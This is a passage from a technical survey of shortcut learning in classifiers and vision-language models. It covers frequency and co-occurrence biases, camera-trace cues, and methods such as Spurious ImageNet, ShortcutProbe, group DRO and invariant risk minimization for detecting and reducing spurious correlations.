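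The researchers attribute this to how many classes each model compares a picture with during training. An ordinary classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 classes at each step, so a rare class always competes with all the common ones. CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in the same batch. In a captioned version of part of ImageNet, a batch of 1,024 pictures contained about 600 classes, and a batch of web data covers a far smaller share of the concepts on the web. To test this explanation, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier to choose among a random subset of the classes at each step. Its bias towards common labels fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on captions that contained little more than class names.

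More descriptive captions and more data further weakened the link between class frequency and accuracy, while extreme imbalance strengthened it. These results concern frequency bias, and a model that spreads its answers evenly over the classes can still rely on shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass.

Concept frequency still matters. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) sorts the ImageNet classes into 25 groups by how often they occur in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web pictures. Average accuracy rises by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in frequency, although some frequent classes still do badly. Averaging over groups of 40 classes hides much of the variation between classes, which may explain why this trend looks so clear when Wen, Zhao and colleagues found a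 comparatively weak correlation.

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for groups of concepts. However, counting how often captions mention a concept doesn't measure how often it appears in the images. Almost every photograph shows some texture, but captions seldom name it. The model may have low accuracy on a rarely mentioned concept simply because it had too little to learn from.

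### Unusual companions

The frequency of single concepts also predicts how well CLIP handles combinations of objects that it never saw together, according to *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025). But combinations have an effect of their own. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, separated the two by measuring how much more often two words share a caption than chance would predict. Their measure is pointwise mutual information:

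$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose "broom" occurs in one caption in 10,000 and "witch" in one in 1,000. By chance, they would appear together in one caption in 10 million. If they actually appear together in one in 100,000, the ratio is 100, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the natural log of that ratio, is about 4.6. Two rare words can therefore have a higher PMI than two common ones.

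Qu and Xie generated pictures that each combined an ImageNet object with an accessory, then tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than for the 5% with the lowest. The gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points in the smallest model to 13.4 in the largest.

A second test, on real photographs, is more convincing because the image generator might have drawn unusual combinations badly. Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of an accessory onto ImageNet photographs, covering at most a tenth of each. Although the main object stayed the same, accuracy was still 10 points lower with the least expected accessories than with the most expected ones. This counts as a shortcut because the accessory affects the answer without defining the object. The cause is co-occurrence,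 which requires neither a large superclass nor classes that are close in meaning.

Models built on CLIP inherit the effect. LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, answered questions less accurately when the concepts in them rarely occurred together. It also tended to answer "yes" when the concepts often occurred together, regardless of the correct answer.

### Answering from the familiar version

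Most chickens have two legs, so a model can usually say how many legs a chicken has without using the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving animals an extra leg, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and changing flags, chessboards and optical illusions. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version. On animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly.

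The models' image encoders mostly captured the change. A simple classifier using only the encoders' features identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the models lost the information after the encoding stage.

Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and lowered the share of familiar answers to 35.12%. The background evidently encouraged the familiar answer, but only about half of the answers that moved away from it became correct. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27% of all answers, so part of the problem is difficulty with counting itself.

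Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, separated the two causes better by using mostly small counts and testing people on the same pictures. Their dataset has 554 pairs of an ordinary picture and a version with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. People chose the right number for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, and 77% of their errors on altered pictures gave the usual number. If the models had just counted badly, more of their errors would have been other numbers.

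Newer commercial models also do worse on altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but reached only 47.5% on altered ones, below the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%). Alzahrani and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning for this comparison. Turning it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The rise from 17.05% to 49.5% is not a measure of progress between 2025 and 2026 because the two tests differ too much.

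Models seem to give the usual number because they recognize the subject in the picture. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results hardly changed. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Models were much more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there was an extra part (22% to 36%).

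This is a shortcut in the sense used here. For a question about legs, the visible legs are the core feature, and the kind of animal is a cue that nearly always leads to the same answer as counting them. Simple frequency bias would produce the most common number for every animal, but these models answer two for birds and four for dogs. Overrepresentation is a plausible cause, since ordinary chickens vastly outnumber three-legged ones on the web, but neither study measured how training data affected the models' answers.

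Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, examined how models weigh a picture against an expectation. In one example, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. They tested 11 open models on pictures like this one, using only cases where the model gave the expected answer when it had no picture. With the picture, the models preferred the answer it supported in 64% to 82% of cases. The researchers then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted the results with

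$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives the answer the picture supports, $\tau$ measures how clear the picture is, and $\pi$ is the strength of the model's expectation without a picture. For LLaVA-NeXT, $b$ is 0.19, so each extra unit of expectation multiplies the odds of the picture's answer by about 0.83. Picture clarity and expectation both clearly influenced 10 of the 11 models, and their effects added up independently.

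This resembles the husky and wolf calculation, which multiplies the prior odds by the visual evidence. A model that weighs evidence this way still uses the picture, though it may give the prior odds too much weight. The formula describes a tendency and explains only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so most of what determines a particular answer is still unknown.

Most of the visual evidence comes from the object itself. Turning the eagle grey can change the answer, while greying an equal area elsewhere has almost no effect. Three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also depend on the object. They kept the picture's answer in 83% to 91% of cases when shown only the unexpected object, compared with 30% to 51% when shown a random crop of the same size.

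However, a closer view doesn't help every model. In *Believing Is Seeing*, seven of nine open models were significantly less likely to give the answer shown in the picture when it was cropped to the object than when they saw the whole picture. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) likewise reports that crops and zoomed views helped closed models but did little for several open ones or made them worse. An object's surroundings can therefore suggest the wrong answer and still help a model recognize the object.

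### Camera traces

Large and varied training sets also contain shortcuts that people can't see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies the traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels, such as those from JPEG compression, sharpening or a particular aperture. These traces vary with the subject of the photograph. In LAION's web pictures, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

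Stojnić and colleagues measured the link between class and JPEG settings with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. It was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in the full ImageNet. Networks trained on the full ImageNet were consistently more sensitive to the traces, even though it has about 20 times as many classes. This comparison doesn't control for other differences between the datasets, so the researchers also created the link themselves.

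Researchers assigned each ImageNet-1k class one of 22 JPEG settings. They then recompressed the training images, using the class's setting for a chosen share of them and a random setting for the rest. A ResNet-50 trained on images with a strong link between class and setting did worse on the original test images but better on test images with the same link, because it had learned to use compression as a sign of the class.

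To measure this reliance directly, the researchers classified pictures by their nearest neighbours in the network's features, first with the correct class sharing the test picture's JPEG setting and then with the wrong classes sharing it. The pictures' contents stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy came from the processing. This difference grew as the link between JPEG settings and classes in the training data became stronger. Networks trained on strong JPEG links also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, which suggests that they had learned to pick up low-level traces in general.

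The same held for models trained on captions. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures each from LAION, in which the link between topic and camera settings was strong, natural or weak. Camera type misled models most when they were trained on the strongly linked set, and usually least when they were trained on the weakly linked set.

These experiments provide the clearest causal evidence of a shortcut in this group, because the researchers controlled the correlation and measured reliance on it. The effect is much smaller when the correlation occurs naturally than when it is planted. The researchers tested a network trained on generated pictures of the ImageNet classes, which they describe as comparable to one trained on the originals. Changing which class shared the test picture's processing altered its accuracy by 2.00 points for JPEG settings and 6.06 points for resizing.

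The study didn't vary the size of a superclass or the similarity of its classes, but it makes the label-overlap argument more plausible. For two dog breeds, camera traces could add a cue that no one would notice by looking at the photographs.

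## How to detect these shortcuts

In the JPEG experiments, researchers knew which cue to test because they had planted it. Someone who checks a finished classifier usually has only a list of classes and a record of errors, and has to find the cue first. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Count the classes and training pictures in each superclass, and estimate the coverage of attributes such as sofas or people in each class.
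2. List the pairs of classes that are close in meaning, and the pairs that the network represents alike.
3. Compare errors within superclasses with errors across them.
4. Form a hypothesis about a cue that could explain the errors.
5. Remove the cue from test pictures, add it to others, or reverse which class it goes with.
6. Measure accuracy separately for each combination of class and cue.

The first three steps only show where to look. Pairs of classes that are close in the network's representation but far apart in WordNet deserve particular attention. For example, *DORA* (2022) compares these two distances and finds that a ResNet-18 treats "broom" and "safe" as similar, which it attributes to a spurious correlation.

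The share of a network's errors that fall on related classes can be compared with the share expected if errors were spread evenly. In ImageNet-1k, about 12% of the wrong answers for a dog would then name another breed, because 119 of the other 999 classes are breeds. For a family of eight classes, the figure would be 0.7%. A much higher share suggests that the classes look alike, but their usual surroundings may also be alike. Errors across superclasses can be more revealing. Bees and hummingbirds share little anatomy, so a network that confuses them may be responding to something else in the picture.

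Before editing any examples, Ravuru and Srivastava run a quick check on examples that contain a cue but lack the label associated with it, such as sentence pairs that contain "never" but are not contradictions. If the model predicts "contradiction" more often for these than for pairs without the word, the cue is worth testing properly. One of their ten cues, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its label by 10, but they could not confirm that either BERT or RoBERTa relied on it.

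### A worked example

Suppose we suspect that a classifier uses sofas to tell basset hounds from bloodhounds. In an invented test set of 2,000 pictures, 95% of the basset hounds and 5% of the bloodhounds are on a sofa.

| | On a sofa | Not on a sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Basset hound | 931 of 950 correct (98%) | 20 of 50 correct (40%) |
| Bloodhound | 15 of 50 correct (30%) | 931 of 950 correct (98%) |

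Average accuracy is 94.9%, and accuracy by class is similar, at 95.1% for basset hounds and 94.6% for bloodhounds. The problem shows up only in the worst-group accuracy, which is 30%. Real classifiers can have gaps this large. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 95.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 45.6% for ordinary training on CelebA hair colour. On a set of chest X-rays, grouped by diagnosis, race and gender, the figures were 90.8% and 22.0%.

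The table alone doesn't prove that the sofa is responsible, since dogs photographed outdoors may also be smaller or partly hidden. A stronger test is to edit the images of the 950 bloodhounds that aren't on a sofa, adding one behind each dog. As a control, the tester would add a different object behind the same dogs, because the editing itself may confuse the network. If accuracy collapses with the sofa but not with the control, the network relies on sofas.

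Small groups make these measurements imprecise. With 50 pictures, an accuracy of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. ImageNet-1k has 50 validation pictures per class, so a combination that makes up 5% of a class would appear in only two or three of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that the shortage of such examples also made choosing between models on a validation set unreliable. Testers will often have to collect or create pictures of the rare combinations themselves.

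### Separating frequency bias from a shortcut

Frequency bias leaves a different pattern from the sofa shortcut, which lowers accuracy only in the two cells where the breed and the furniture don't match. If basset hounds were far more common in training, the network might call bloodhounds basset hounds both on and off sofas, which would lower accuracy across the whole bloodhound row.

When both problems are present, dividing by class share, as in the husky and wolf example, still separates them. Suppose a bloodhound's anatomy favours the right answer by 4 to 1, and the unbalanced training sets have nine basset hounds for every bloodhound. With the 95% and 5% above, a sofa favours "basset hound" by 19 to 1, and the absence of a sofa favours "bloodhound" by the same odds. The table gives the odds of the wrong answer, "basset hound", so the network is wrong wherever the number is above 1.

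| What affects the classifier | Sofa, uncorrected | No sofa, uncorrected | Sofa, corrected | No sofa, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sofa shortcut | 4.75 | 0.01 | 4.75 | 0.01 |
| Both | 42.75 | 0.12 | 4.75 | 0.01 |

The correction cancels the factor of nine but doesn't change the effect of the sofa. If a difference between sofa and no sofa remains after the correction, it therefore points to a shortcut. If accuracy on bloodhounds stays low in both columns, the network may have learned too little about them.

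This arithmetic is only approximate for real networks. Editing the cue is still the better test, because a network that has memorized its training pictures may give probabilities so extreme that dividing by nine hardly changes them.

### Searching all of ImageNet

Forming the hypothesis is the hardest step to do at scale. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2023) introduced a method that let people screen all 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes in about 13 hours.

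The last layer of their ResNet-50 computes a class's score by multiplying each of 2,048 features by a weight and adding up the products. For every training picture of a class, the researchers kept the products separate and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions in which the pictures differ most. The score of picture $x$ for class $k$ then splits into one contribution per direction:

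$$f_k(x) = \alpha_1(x) + \alpha_2(x) + \dots + \alpha_{2048}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Each direction tends to pick out a subgroup of the training pictures. For "hummingbird", one direction responds to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in about 15% of the class's training pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

To see what a direction represents, the researchers altered a plain grey image to increase that direction's contribution, much as DeepDream alters photographs. They used a network trained to resist tiny misleading changes, because an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise. For each class, they did this for the 128 directions with the most variation and kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to that class.

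A person then looked at each generated image, the five training pictures with the largest contribution, and maps of the regions responsible. The person marked a direction as spurious if all of these mainly showed something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

The researchers then tested whether a cue alone could trigger the label. They ranked the 9 million pictures in Open Images by a direction's contribution and looked for ones that showed the cue without the object. Where Open Images had too few, they added photographs from Flickr. Four classifiers labelled feeders without birds "hummingbird", graffiti without trains "freight car", eucalyptus without koalas "koala", and jets of water without boats "fireboat". Some also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although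 "bee" is one of ImageNet's classes.

The fireboat result shows how uneven coverage can cause errors. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains but are more common in those of fireboats, and the network misclassified many fountains as fireboats. The two classes aren't close in meaning, and neither belongs to a superclass as large as the dogs.

For each of 100 cues, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 pictures that show the cue without the object. They used this dataset, Spurious ImageNet, to measure how well a classifier separates these pictures from pictures that contain the object. The score is the probability that the classifier rates the object's class as more likely for a random picture of the object than for a random cue-only picture, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A large convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L, scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet-1k alone and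 0.910 when first trained on the full ImageNet.

The full ImageNet has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus. Giving a cue its own label may weaken the shortcut, but the full dataset also has many more pictures, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

Spurious ImageNet can't show how often a feeder makes a network predict "hummingbird", because the researchers included only pictures that had already misled at least two of four classifiers. The method is also poorly suited to similar classes. A network probably won't classify a picture of an empty sofa as "basset hound", so the test would find no shortcut. But the sofa could still affect which of two breeds the network predicts when a dog is in the picture. Finding that kind of shortcut requires the table of class and cue.

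### Automatic proposals

A language model can also suggest cues. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for 32 things that often appear with an object and filtered out unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object. An object detector then ranked real pictures by how clearly they showed each cue. The researchers compared a model's accuracy on the 50 or 100 highest-ranked pictures with its accuracy on the same number of lowest-ranked ones.

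Llama-3.2 recognized 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. For the 100 ImageNet classes in Spurious ImageNet, Qwen3.5-9B recognized 97.0% of objects with their strongest cue and 83.3% without it. When the object was absent, the cue raised the rate of false sightings from 1.9% to 18.8%. Bird feeders also led LLaVA to report birds that weren't there.

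These gaps are probably somewhat overestimated, because Hosseini and colleagues reported the cue with the biggest gap for each class, and with 50 pictures on each side, chance alone can produce gaps of several points. However, they checked the results against a random baseline and concluded that the signals were real. A more basic limitation is that the pictures with and without a cue are different photographs, so they may differ in other ways.

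Language models mostly propose objects that obviously appear with the target object. To find less obvious ones, *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) generated images that made a vision-language model report an object that a separate detector did not find. It then searched a web collection for real photographs that resembled these images and caused the same mistake. For PaliGemma, this produced 3,895 groups of misleading photographs, compared with 1,892 from text descriptions written by a language model. One group showed beads that PaliGemma took for a leopard. The researchers suggest the cause may be "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, although the photographs showed other kinds of beads.

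*SPELUNKA* (Parent and Agarwal, 2026) compares how often an attribute appears in an image search model's top results for a query with how often it appears in the whole collection. Across four datasets, the method scored an average of 0.93 at identifying images strongly associated with a query, where chance is 0.5. Core features will also be more common in the top results, so someone still has to decide which associations are spurious.

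### ShortcutProbe

Zheng and colleagues' detector, ShortcutProbe, searches the network's features without naming any cues. It starts with pictures of different classes that the network labels the same. If a network labels both waterbirds and some landbirds "waterbird", whatever the two sets have in common, such as water in the background, may be a shortcut.

The detector learns a small number $K$ of directions, stored as the columns of a matrix $A$. It projects a picture's features $v$ onto them:

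$$s = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v$$

Training adjusts $A$ until the projection $s$ alone is enough to produce the shared prediction, both for pictures that belong to the class and for pictures mistaken for it. A penalty keeps $s$ close to $v$. The method needs pictures the network wasn't trained on, because the network gets nearly all of its training pictures right, so there are few mistakes there to learn from.

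Retraining the network to stop using these directions raised worst-group accuracy, but that doesn't prove that the detector had found the shortcuts, because retraining still helped when Zheng and colleagues used a detector with random directions. On the chest X-rays, the best value of $K$ was 6, which matches the number of race and gender combinations in the data, but this single match is only suggestive.

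Similar classes are a problem for ShortcutProbe. Basset hounds and bloodhounds both have long ears and loose skin, and a network may confuse the two breeds because of these shared features. ShortcutProbe could then treat the features as shortcuts even though they are core features of both breeds.

### Recurring concepts in sound

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested a detector on sounds where they knew the likely shortcut. They chose five classes and paired each with a sound that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. In one version of the training data, every clip of the target class contained the companion sound and no other clip did. In the other version, no clip contained it.

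To find out what a classifier used, the researchers divided each clip into tenth-of-a-second segments and masked some of them to see which ones affected the output. They then silenced all but the most important 10% and had six audio-language models describe what was left. For each class, a language model condensed each audio-language model's descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts. The researchers kept the concepts that appeared for at least three of the six models.

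The next table covers classifiers trained with the companion sound. Recall here is the average of the share of target clips recognized and the share of other clips correctly rejected.

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Concept matching the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
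| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

Recall fell significantly for four pairs, and the method clearly identified the companion for three of them. For birds and wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which a person would have to trace back to wind by listening. The fall for birds may also overstate the shortcut, because a classifier trained without wind still did about 8 points better on the windy clips, so those clips may just be easier.

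The dog and clock pair is the most instructive because it shows that even a perfect correlation need not lead to a noticeable shortcut. A clock predicted "dog" perfectly in the training data, yet removing the clock made no significant difference (p = 0.433). The concepts were barking, whimpering, grunting and sneezing, and none involved a clock. Perhaps the network relied little on the clock because a bark is so much easier to detect than ticking. With only 50 dog clips in each test set, however, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

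### False alarms

A detector can flag a cue that is actually a core feature, because which features are core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. Ravuru and Srivastava's statistical filter flagged ten words or patterns in each of two sets of film reviews, but these were sentiment words, and sentiment is what the task measures. In the audio study, a classifier trained without laughter produced the concept "crowd noise" for applause, and it isn't clear whether crowd noise is a shortcut or part of applause.

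The same survey describes detectors that assume shortcuts are easier to learn than core features, some of which examine what a network learns in its first epochs. This assumption is risky on a dataset like ImageNet-1k because networks learn superclasses first, so such a detector might flag as shortcuts the snouts and fur that distinguish dogs from everything else.

Maps of important regions can also mislead. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks with and without planted cues and found that such maps sometimes indicated reliance on a cue that the network didn't use. The cue-conflict test can show that a network prefers texture, but not that texture is incidental to the class.

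### Misses

Adebayo and colleagues also found that three types of explanation were ineffective when users didn't know what cue to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may work in this situation. Inspecting pictures by eye would not have revealed the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

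Grouping maps can reveal patterns that single maps don't. Delzer and Bender describe SpRAy, a method that clusters similar maps. When half of the pictures of the digit 0 were red, the maps formed two clusters, one for recognition by colour and one for recognition by shape. But SpRAy struggled with complex features and with very rare combinations of class and cue. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara and Manickam, 2026) similarly groups maps from five datasets into recurring spatial patterns with different error rates. Like single maps, these patterns can't show whether a model relies on a dog's coat or its outline.

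Every method can also detect only the cues it can represent. Ravuru and Srivastava express each cue as a rule a computer can check, such as whether a word is present, so their method cannot detect topic, style or class imbalance. In a dataset of online comments, it found words for six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset's creators marked, but missed "male" and "female".

Finally, a network may use several cues that each support the same prediction. If a basset hound is on a sofa with a cushion and a blanket, removing the sofa may not change the prediction because the network can still rely on the cushion. Removing all three would show that the network relies on them, but not how much each one contributes. When several cues occur in one text, Ravuru and Srivastava remove them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any single cue.

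## How to reduce these shortcuts

Methods for reducing shortcuts may change how much each class or example counts in training, which features a network can use, or the pictures themselves. Most need information beyond the class labels, and each addresses only some of the causes.

| What the method changes | Cause it addresses | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weight or score of each class | Unequal class sizes | Class sizes |
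| Weight of each class, by variety | Unequal variety, and closeness between classes | The network's own features |
| How classes share attributes | Attributes that are rare in one class | Attribute labels |
| Weight of each class-cue combination | A known cue | Whether each picture shows the cue |
| Consistency between environments | A cue whose strength varies | Where each example comes from |
| Regions of the picture | Cues outside the object | The superclass, and a model such as CLIP |
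| The training pictures | Cues that an image generator can alter | Correct labels for the altered pictures |

### Correcting for class size

The simplest methods use only the number of pictures in each class. Resampling shows the network rare classes more often, or common classes less often. Reweighting instead increases the loss on rare classes. Ma and colleagues point out that resampling either repeats pictures, which encourages memorization, or drops them, which discards information.

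Logit adjustment corrects the scores that go into the softmax function, which researchers call logits. If class $k$ has the score $s_k$ and makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the training pictures, its corrected score is

$$s_k' = s_k - \log \pi_k$$

*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives this correction from Bayes' rule. An ideal network's probability for a class is proportional to the class's share of the training data times the likelihood of the picture within that class. Subtracting the logarithm of that share from the class's score removes the share's effect.

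Subtracting the log of each class's share from its score has the same effect as the division by class share in the husky and wolf example. With 900 huskies and 100 wolves, the scores for the wolf-like animal might be 1.10 for husky and 0 for wolf. Subtracting $\log 0.9$ and $\log 0.1$ changes them to 1.20 and 2.30, which makes the probability of "wolf" 75%, as before. With 500 animals of each kind, both scores rise by 0.69, so the model still labels the wolf on grass "husky".

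The correction can't remove the grass cue because it leaves the second factor unchanged, and that factor includes the link between huskies and grass. As *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes, the correction relies on the usual assumption that only the class sizes change between training and testing. A shortcut fails when something else changes, such as how often huskies appear on grass.

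A variant replaces the training shares $\pi_k$ with the shares expected in use, $\pi_k^{\text{use}}$, by adding $\log(\pi_k^{\text{use}}/\pi_k)$ to each class's score (*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, 2022). If 30% of the animals the classifier encounters in use are wolves, it gives the same animal a 56% probability of being a wolf.

This could also correct a bias towards a large superclass. Suppose dogs make up 12% of the training pictures but only 1% of the pictures a classifier will see. The rule lowers every breed's score by about 2.5 and raises every other score by about 0.1. But because all the breeds' scores move together, a classifier that labels a bloodhound "basset hound" when there is a sofa in the picture would still do so. The ordinary correction would change little in ImageNet-1k, where differences in class size can change the gap between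 two scores by at most 0.57.

Logit adjustment also needs accurate probabilities. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that class sizes can be a poor measure of the bias a network has learned, and estimates that bias from the network's own predictions. Another option is to add $\log \pi_k$ to the scores during training and leave it out at test time, so that the network doesn't need to learn the class sizes. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey, advises using only one form of logit adjustment. Combining logit adjustment with balanced sampling can also overcorrect. For example, if balanced sampling has already raised the wolf's probability to 75%, subtracting the logarithms as well would raise it to 96%.

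None of these methods gives the network new information about a rare class. If all five wolves in a training set face left, repeating each picture 100 times produces 500 pictures of wolves facing left. Hackstein and Bender make the same objection to reweighting, which encourages the network to give the right answer but not to reach it for the right reason.

### Weighting by variety and sharing attributes

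Ma and colleagues divide the loss on each picture by the semantic scale of its class, a measure of the variety within the class, adjusted for how close the class is to others. Classes with little variety or many close neighbours therefore count for more. The scale depends on the network's features, which change quickly at first, so the researchers train normally for five epochs and then recompute the scales at every step from stored recent features.

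This method was tested on ImageNet-LT and compared with weights based on the effective number of examples. The table gives accuracy by the number of training images per class.

| Training | Over 100 | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Weighted by effective number | 39.6% | 32.7% | 16.8% | 33.2% |
| Weighted by semantic scale | 67.3% | 42.5% | 21.4% | 49.2% |

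Weighting by semantic scale helped rare classes without hurting common ones. It added between 1.2 and 3.4 points when combined with seven other methods for unequal classes.

Accuracy can improve without the network relying less on shortcuts. Every picture in a class gets the same weight, so a basset hound on a sofa counts as much as one on grass. Giving basset hounds more weight strengthens the network's reliance on whatever features distinguish them from similar breeds, which could include the sofa.

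Ahammed and colleagues work with pairs of a class and an attribute, such as one bird species and one wing colour. Their coverage-aware method, SemCovNet, needs attribute labels for the training pictures. For each pair, it combines the average features of the pair's own pictures, $\bar{z}$, with a shared description, $m$, which draws on the rest of the class and on the same attribute in other classes. The network learns to match the target

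$$t = \alpha \bar{z} + (1-\alpha)\,m, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n+r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures of the pair, and $r$ is larger for attributes whose appearance varies more. If $r$ is 10, the description of a pair with 90 pictures is based 90% on those pictures and 10% on the shared description. With 10 pictures the split is even, and with none the pair's description is entirely the shared one.

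The gains were small. For the quarter of pairs with the lowest coverage, the F1 score for recognizing attributes rose by about 0.02 on CelebA and by 0.001 to 0.002 on CUB. In the CUB test that removed the evidence for 24 pairs, SemCovNet's quality score was 0.682, compared with 0.661 for a method that gives rare pairs more weight. But SemCovNet already led 0.679 to 0.650 before the removal, so its lead isn't evidence of special protection against missing examples.

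On Waterbirds, SemCovNet's worst-group accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 81.6% for training on the same attributes without sharing. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Methods that directly target the combinations of bird and background did better, and the best reached 92.3%.

### Groups and environments

If the cue is known, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) can target it. The method divides the training set into combinations of class and cue and minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

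$$\min_w \max_g R_g(w)$$

Here $R_g(w)$ is the average loss on group $g$ for a network with weights $w$. In the sofa example, the worst group would be bloodhounds on sofas, so the network could no longer reach a low loss by labeling every dog on a sofa a basset hound.

Group DRO requires labels for which training pictures show the cue, as well as examples in which the cue and class don't appear in their usual pairing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on two versions of Waterbirds in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 87.2% on the usual version, but only from 46.4% to 56.5% on a version in which every bird appears on its usual background.

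Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no cue labels. It trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. It reached 86.4% on the usual version and 61.3% on the one without exceptions. JTT may work less well for similar classes, since many of the first network's mistakes could be look-alike breeds or mislabelled animals rather than exceptions to a cue.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) doesn't need cue labels either, but it needs examples from at least two environments, such as different websites or hospitals, in which the cue has different strengths. It looks for features that allow a single classifier to be the best possible one in every environment. Grunenwald and colleagues use a common approximation:

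$$\min_w \sum_e \left[ R_e(1) + \lambda \left( R_e'(1) \right)^2 \right]$$

$R_e(c)$ is the average loss in environment $e$ after multiplying all the network's scores by $c$, and $R_e'(1)$ is its slope at $c = 1$. The slope is zero if making the scores slightly larger or smaller wouldn't lower the loss in that environment. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two classes, and a cue indicates the correct one 70% of the time in one environment and 90% of the time in another of the same size. A network trained on both together will learn to assign 80% probability to the class the cue indicates. That is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second, so the slopes in IRM's penalty are about 0.14 and −0.14, and both increase the penalty. A core feature that is right 80% of the time in each environment adds nothing to it. IRM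 therefore favours the core feature, even though the two would be equally useful in ordinary training.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) behaves like ordinary training if the shortcut cue is equally strong in both training environments. Two sets of dog pictures from the same image search would probably help little, but using pictures from homes as one environment and pictures from dog shows as the other might work.

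Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on three text tasks, creating a shortcut in three different ways for each. When the shortcut was reversed, IRM raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, and for every pair of professions in the biography experiment. But on data like the training data, it lowered accuracy in the nine combinations by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

These conditions favour IRM because the researchers built the environments to differ in the strength of the cue. They cite earlier work in which IRM had no consistent advantage on naturally occurring groups of data but did better when the environments differed in a known bias.

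The penalty also has to be the right strength. In an experiment that planted actors' names in film reviews, a strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with misleading names from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty slightly improved overall accuracy, but the model relied on the names more than it did with the strong penalty.

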